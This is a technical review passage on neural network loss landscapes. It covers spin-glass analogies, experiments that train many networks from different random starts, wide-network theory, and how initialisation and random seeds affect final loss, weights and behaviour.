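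Aging has also been reported in grokking, in which a network begins to do well on new examples only long after it has fitted the training examples. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) follows copies of a network that separate at a chosen moment. Copies that separated at the start diverged in two stages with a plateau between them, while copies that separated after 100 or 1,000 steps stayed nearly identical for a long time. The paper calls this compelling evidence of glass-like dynamics. The slower separation of older copies is weak evidence, because systems can also slow with age in a convex bowl, but the plateau is harder to explain that way.

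*Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine* (2025) treats the network itself as a physical system with spins and a temperature. The network's central layers reach equilibrium after about 10,000 time steps, while layers near the input and output are still aging, so a single relaxation time would not describe the whole network. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) applies a method of calculation from spin-glass theory to the loss of an actual class of networks. Following Cugliandolo and Kurchan, it splits the training dynamics into a fast part that settles and a slow part that ages.

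Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, adapt a spin-glass quantity called local entropy to measure what share of the directions leading away from a trained solution still have low loss at a given distance. They applied it to networks with about 2,500 weights and 512 training examples, and compared data sets by how often neighbouring examples had different labels. The more often they did, the more sharply the share of low-loss directions fell close to the solution. Networks trained to tell the digit 0 from 1 still classified 97.9 per cent of the training images correctly after their weights had changed by a root-mean-square amount of 1, in an average that favours networks with low loss. For 4 and 9 the figure was 89.3 per cent.

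In Bae and Jeong's experiments, random labels made the task harder and also changed the shape of the landscape. The share of low-loss directions fell steeply near the solution and then rose again at intermediate distances, which did not happen in any of the natural digit tasks they examined. They warn that results derived from random data may describe a geometry that the randomness created. Their experiments do not test the spin-glass derivation directly, but that derivation relies on random data throughout.

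## Training the same network from many starting points

In 2014 and 2015, two overlapping groups tested the spin-glass argument by running descent many times on spin glasses and on small networks, then comparing where the runs ended.

Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each of five widths, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on the 10 × 10 MNIST images. They drew the initial weights uniformly from a unit cube and trained for 200 passes through the data with a decreasing learning rate. As in their spin-glass simulations, the results clustered more tightly as the size grew.

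### What the rescaling hides

Comparing different sizes requires a common scale. In spin-glass theory, energies grow in proportion to the dimension, so Choromanska and colleagues divided them by the dimension. They had no such theory for networks, so they fitted the average loss with a curve of the form exp(αnᵝ), where n is the number of hidden units, and divided each loss by the curve's value at that width. This makes the average loss about the same at every width, leaving only the relative spread to compare.

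Suppose narrow networks ended at a loss of 0.40 ± 0.04 and wide ones at 0.10 ± 0.005. After rescaling, both groups would centre on 1, with spreads of 10 and 5 per cent. The graph would correctly show that the wide networks agree better, but not that their loss is three quarters lower or how far below 0.10 it could go. In the spin glass with p = 3, we know that the runs end within 1.4 per cent of the lowest energy. Nobody knew the lowest loss of these networks, so the experiment cannot show that their minima were close to it. The plotted losses are also test losses, whereas the theory concerns the training loss.

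Choromanska and colleagues checked whether the runs had stopped at high saddles by computing the Hessian at the final points of networks with 10 to 100 hidden units. They treated eigenvalues smaller than 0.001 in magnitude as zero. The index fraction, which is the share of eigenvalues that are negative, was zero or on the order of 0.01. In a network with 25 hidden units and about 2,750 weights, 0.01 is roughly 28 downward directions, so runs with that fraction had not reached a minimum. The researchers also tried simulated annealing, which changes the weights at random instead of following the gradient. Stochastic gradient descent did at least as well, which suggests that saddles were not limiting its performance.

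The correlation between training loss and test loss fell with width:

| Hidden units | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Choromanska and colleagues concluded that searching for the lowest possible training loss is of limited use and may lead to overfitting. But the correlation between training and test loss is positive at every width, so runs with a lower training loss still tended to do better on the test set. A correlation also falls when one of the two quantities varies less. Suppose the test loss is the training loss plus an unrelated random amount whose spread is the same at every width. If the spread of the training losses shrinks by a factor of 2.6, the correlation drops from 0.76 to 0.41, even though a given reduction in training loss still lowers the test loss by the same amount on average.

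### Descent with and without noise

In *Explorations on High Dimensional Landscapes* (2014), Sagun, Güney and colleagues ran 5,000 descents for each size of a spin glass with p = 3. The runs stopped at widely scattered energies in low dimensions, but in high dimensions they stopped in a narrow band just above the threshold energy of −1.633, which Sagun and colleagues call the floor.

They found a similar band in a spin glass whose variables form three groups, with one variable from each group in every term. This model is a little closer to a layered network, in which each path takes one weight from each layer. But they had no theory for the model's lowest energy, so they could not tell how far above it the runs ended.

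To imitate stochastic gradient descent, Sagun and colleagues split the spin glass's energy into a sum of independent random parts and followed the slope of one part at a time. Descent with and without this noise reached nearly the same energy in the same number of steps of equal size. They then compared the two methods on networks with two hidden layers, trained on full-size MNIST images:

| Hidden units | Noise | Training loss | Test errors out of 10,000 (standard deviation) |
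|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | No | 0.00045 | 299 (15.5) |
| 50 and 50 | Yes | 0.00039 | 256 (11.6) |
| 500 and 300 | No | 0.00016 | 194 (6.9) |
| 500 and 300 | Yes | 0.00014 | 174 (5.3) |

The training losses are close, so descent evidently did not need noise to escape from traps at high loss on this task. Despite the similar training losses, the noisy runs made 10 to 14 per cent fewer test errors, a larger difference than the usual variation between runs.

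In another experiment, Sagun and colleagues trained student networks to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher network with hidden layers of 500 and 300 units. A student of at least that size can copy the teacher exactly, which they took to mean that it could reach zero loss, but none did. The average training loss for four sizes of student was between 0.0168 and 0.0183, which they conjectured was the floor of the students' loss landscape.

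There may be a simpler explanation. They trained the teacher with cross-entropy, and if they used the same loss for the students, even a perfect copy would not have zero loss. Cross-entropy can reach zero only when the target gives a single answer a probability of 1. For a digit that the teacher rates as 90 per cent likely to be a 0 and 10 per cent likely to be a 6, a perfect copy has a loss of

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325.

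If one image in twenty were this ambiguous and the teacher were certain about the rest, the lowest possible average would be 0.016. The students may therefore have come close to the global minimum.

Sagun and colleagues suggest that networks and spin glasses are both examples of some more general phenomenon that nobody has yet identified. They do not claim that the two are equivalent.

### Several explanations predict the same narrowing

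The narrowing that Choromanska and colleagues observed cannot come from the layered band of minima, because under their derivation, networks with one hidden layer have no spurious minima. Averaging is one other possible cause. In the sum of valleys, it alone makes the relative spread about 4.5 times smaller when the number of valleys rises from 25 to 500.

Larger networks may also avoid bad local minima that still exist. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) proves that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can have bad local minima on any linearly separable data. In one of its examples, with high probability, stochastic gradient descent ends in a local minimum if the network is small enough and finds a global minimum if it is large enough. The spread of final losses would shrink with width here too, even without a band of nearly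 equivalent minima.

Widening the networks in the 2015 experiment from 25 to 500 hidden units increased both the number of weights and the number of weights per training image. The number of weights rose from about 2,750 to 55,000, or from 0.05 to 0.9 for each of MNIST's 60,000 training images. Kerr Winter and Janssen's networks, on a different version of the task, began to fit their data at about 0.18 weights per image. So the wider networks in the 2015 experiment may have agreed because they had more dimensions, or because they had more weights per image.

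Varying the number of examples at a fixed width would be more informative, because the spin-glass derivation does not depend on that number. If the traps disappear because of spare weights, the training loss should reach zero when there are few enough examples, and traps should return as the data set grows.

### Very wide networks that stay near their start

The theory of very wide networks predicts consistent training without any claim about distant minima. In such a network, each weight needs to change only slightly for the output to change a lot. Take an output that is the sum of the contributions of h hidden units, divided by √h. If each outgoing weight moves by about 1/√h in a helpful direction, the output changes by about

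h · (1/√h) · (1/√h) = 1.

With 10,000 units, each weight moves by only about 0.01. Over such a short distance from the starting point w₀, the output is almost a linear function of the weights:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

If the loss is convex in the network's output, as squared error is, then it is almost convex in the weights near w₀. Many bad minima may exist elsewhere, but gradient descent never moves far enough from w₀ to reach them.

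The course of training depends on the neural tangent kernel,

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′),

which measures how much a step that changes the output for x′ also changes the output for x. It is a sum over all the weights, so in a wide network its random parts average out. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel is the same for every random start and stays constant during training. For standard activation functions it also allows the network to fit every example, so the training loss goes to zero from practically every start.

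Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, worked out how much the starting point matters at finite width. With h units per hidden layer, the kernel varies between starting points by about 1/√h. The number of weights N grows as h², so this variation scales as N^(−1/4). They argue that the trained networks' outputs should vary by the same order, so sixteen times as many weights would halve the differences.

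They trained 20 networks of each size on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. Outputs varied most between networks of the same size when that size was only just large enough to fit the data. Well above that size, the variation shrank at about the predicted rate. The theory also predicts that the extra test error due to this variation falls as N^(−1/2), and a fit with the exponent left free gave −0.42. This supports the theory more strongly than a narrowing distribution of losses does, because the theory predicts the rate and applies to the networks' outputs.

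Even so, real networks often leave the region where the theory is accurate. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019, *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*) measured how far the weights of standard image classifiers moved during plain stochastic gradient descent. The distance was about 0.9 times the length of the final weight vector, which is far too large for the linear approximation to be reliable.

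Keeping the weights near their starting values can also harm performance. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) finds that networks generalise worse when they behave like random-feature models, in which the hidden units keep their random weights and only the output layer learns. So although the wide-network theory proves that a non-convex loss can be easy to minimise from nearly any starting point, it probably does not fully describe the networks that work best.

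### When the starting point matters

Large networks are robust to which random weights they start with only if the weights have a suitable size. Consider a layer of ReLU units with n inputs each. Let the inputs have mean square m, and let the weights be independent with mean zero and variance v. Each unit's total then has mean square nvm, and the ReLU removes half of this on average. The signal keeps its size from layer to layer if

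v = 2/n,

the rule that He and colleagues proposed for ReLU networks in 2015, after Glorot and Bengio had made a similar argument for other units in 2010. If the weights are twice as large, the signal doubles at every layer and grows a millionfold over 20 layers. If they are half as large, it shrinks by as much. Either way, training may fail to get going.

Many modern networks rescale their signals at each layer, which removes this problem, but the initial scale can still affect the result. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer residual network of this type on CIFAR-10 with initial weight scales from 0.1 to 2.5. Under stochastic gradient descent with a low learning rate, the networks fitted more than 99.5 per cent of the training images at every scale, but average test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale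 to 58.6 per cent at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 hardly changed this gap.

The effect depends on the training method. With Adam, test accuracy varied by only 4.3 percentage points across the scales. With well-tuned stochastic gradient descent, which used a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered copies of the images, accuracy reached 94.2 per cent and did not vary measurably.

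Das and colleagues explain the difference by how quickly each method erases the initial weights. Weight decay of strength λ multiplies them by about exp(−λΣη), where Ση is the sum of all the step sizes. In one setting, λ was 0.01 and the learning rate fell gradually from 0.01 to zero over 300 passes in batches of 128. The exponent is then between −5 and −6, so the initial weights would shrink to less than 1 per cent of their original size unless the data maintained them. The variation in that setting was 0.3 points. The training procedure thus made the results robust to the initial scale. The networks would have looked equally successful if judged only by training accuracy.

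Small networks can also get stuck at a high training loss. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu, 2016) shows that ten carefully placed data points are enough to trap a network with two sigmoid hidden units. At the local minimum, the network classifies four of the ten points correctly, while other weights get eight right. Świrszcz and colleagues had to use gradient descent to adjust the data points because the network kept escaping from their earlier traps.

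Networks got trapped more often on a simpler data set, a flattened version of exclusive-or with four points. The table shows the share of random starts that led to a solution.

| Hidden units | Exclusive-or, ReLU, gradient descent | Flattened, ReLU, gradient descent | Flattened, sigmoid, gradient descent | Flattened, sigmoid, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 16% | 62% | 0% |
| 3 | 47% | 33% | 100% | 0% |
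| 4 | 70% | 66% | 100% | 2% |
| 5 | 80% | 68% | 100% | 27% |
| 7 | 89% | 86% | 100% | 58% |

Two hidden units are enough to solve the task, so extra units only make a solution easier to find. They help even in networks with far too few dimensions for a theorem about large N to be relevant. With sigmoid units, Adam did far worse than gradient descent, although it was the more robust method in Das and colleagues' experiments.

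Every ReLU network has a trap in which all the units in a layer are off for every training example, so the network gives the same output for all of them. Świrszcz and colleagues prove that this gives a local minimum, at which the network predicts the average target. A wide layer is very unlikely to start training in this state. If there are no biases, and the weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, each unit is off for a given input with probability one half. The chance that all h units in a layer are off for every training example is then at most 2⁻ʰ, or about 3 in 100 million for 25 units.

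Liu and colleagues chose bad starting points for large networks. They first trained a network on copies of the images with random labels, then used the resulting weights as the start for training on the correct labels. With plain stochastic gradient descent, an 18-layer residual network fitted all the CIFAR-10 training images from either start, but its test accuracy was 84.8 per cent from a random start and 56.0 per cent from the pretrained one. The weights moved about 0.2 times their final length from the pretrained start, compared with about 0.95 from a random start, so descent had reached a nearby solution.

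Adding weight decay and randomly altered images almost closed the gap: accuracy was 94.7 per cent from random starts and 94.2 per cent from chosen ones. Ordinary initialisation would never produce the chosen starts, so these results do not contradict the claim about random ones. But they show that solutions with the lowest possible classification error on the training set can differ in accuracy by nearly 30 points on new images. The spin-glass argument covers only the heights of minima, so it does not distinguish between such solutions.

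### Similar loss, different networks

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, usually the initial weights and the order of the examples. Recent studies of networks trained from different seeds can distinguish similarity in loss, in weights and in behaviour.

Networks trained from different starting points reach nearly the same loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a language model with 300 million parameters five times for each of three kinds of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. A difference of 0.008 means that one model gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) about 0.8 per cent more probability on average. If the two sources of randomness were independent, changing both should have given a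 standard deviation of about 0.0105. The measured 0.0082 could mean that any small disturbance produces most of the variation, but five runs of each kind are too few to be sure.

The results in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) imply that runs of a 124-million-parameter language model with different initial weights or data orders typically differ by 0.01 to 0.02. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tasks for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model, though scores on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points.

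The time a run takes to reach a low loss can vary much more than the loss itself. *Eddeep* (2026) describes a network that corrects distortions in brain scans. Across six seeds, the best validation losses varied by only 0.44 per cent, but one run stayed on its initial plateau for 47 passes through the data, while most left it after 4 to 12.

Training runs that reach similar performance can still end at different weights. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a 20-layer residual network, changed a single initial weight in one, and trained both on the same sequence of CIFAR-10 images. The copies reached similar performance, but the loss rose substantially along the straight line between their final weights. Making the same change only 0.5 per cent of the way through training had much less effect.

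Reordering the hidden units did not lower the barrier, so these copies do not seem to be the same solution with its units in a different order. But the matching method is approximate, and a curved, low-loss path may still connect them. Wider and shallower networks were more stable. Kwok and colleagues suggest this is because such networks behave more like the very wide networks in the theory.

Networks with similar scores can also give different answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Accuracy was consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual multiple-choice questions was only moderate, with a kappa of about 0.5. Kappa is 0 when models agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. If there are four options and the models choose each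 equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to 62.5 per cent of questions.

Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, with sudden jumps in the loss and lower final accuracy. Both were among the ten runs of the largest model, so a larger network was not automatically more reliable.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds of the same models throughout training. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, predictions from different seeds became less alike, even though every model's loss was falling. In the larger models, the predictions then slowly became more alike again, while in the smallest they ended about as far apart as they began. Predictions were most similar for common words and function words. For rare words, they differed more after training than before it.

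These language models lack the spare capacity that the wide-network theory requires. The largest has 410 million parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or more than 700 per parameter, so it could not fit them all and its loss stayed well above zero. The models' losses agree anyway, perhaps partly because each loss is a mean over a huge number of predictions, so a model's advantage on some words can offset its weakness on others. Part of the loss is also the same for every model, because no model can remove the unpredictability of text.

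Networks trained from different seeds can perform similarly on average but differ widely in particular abilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), performance on some language tasks fell into two groups across seeds, even when the researchers measured it by a continuous loss. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines how often one can prove that small changes to an input will not alter a network's answer. This measure had a standard deviation of 28.8 per cent across ten seeds. In an earlier study with 50 seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was 0.1 per cent.

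Such differences may not show up in the average loss. Suppose some seeds learn a skill that matters for one token in a thousand and lowers the loss on those tokens by 2. The average loss then falls by only 0.002, a quarter of the standard deviation between runs of the 300-million-parameter model.
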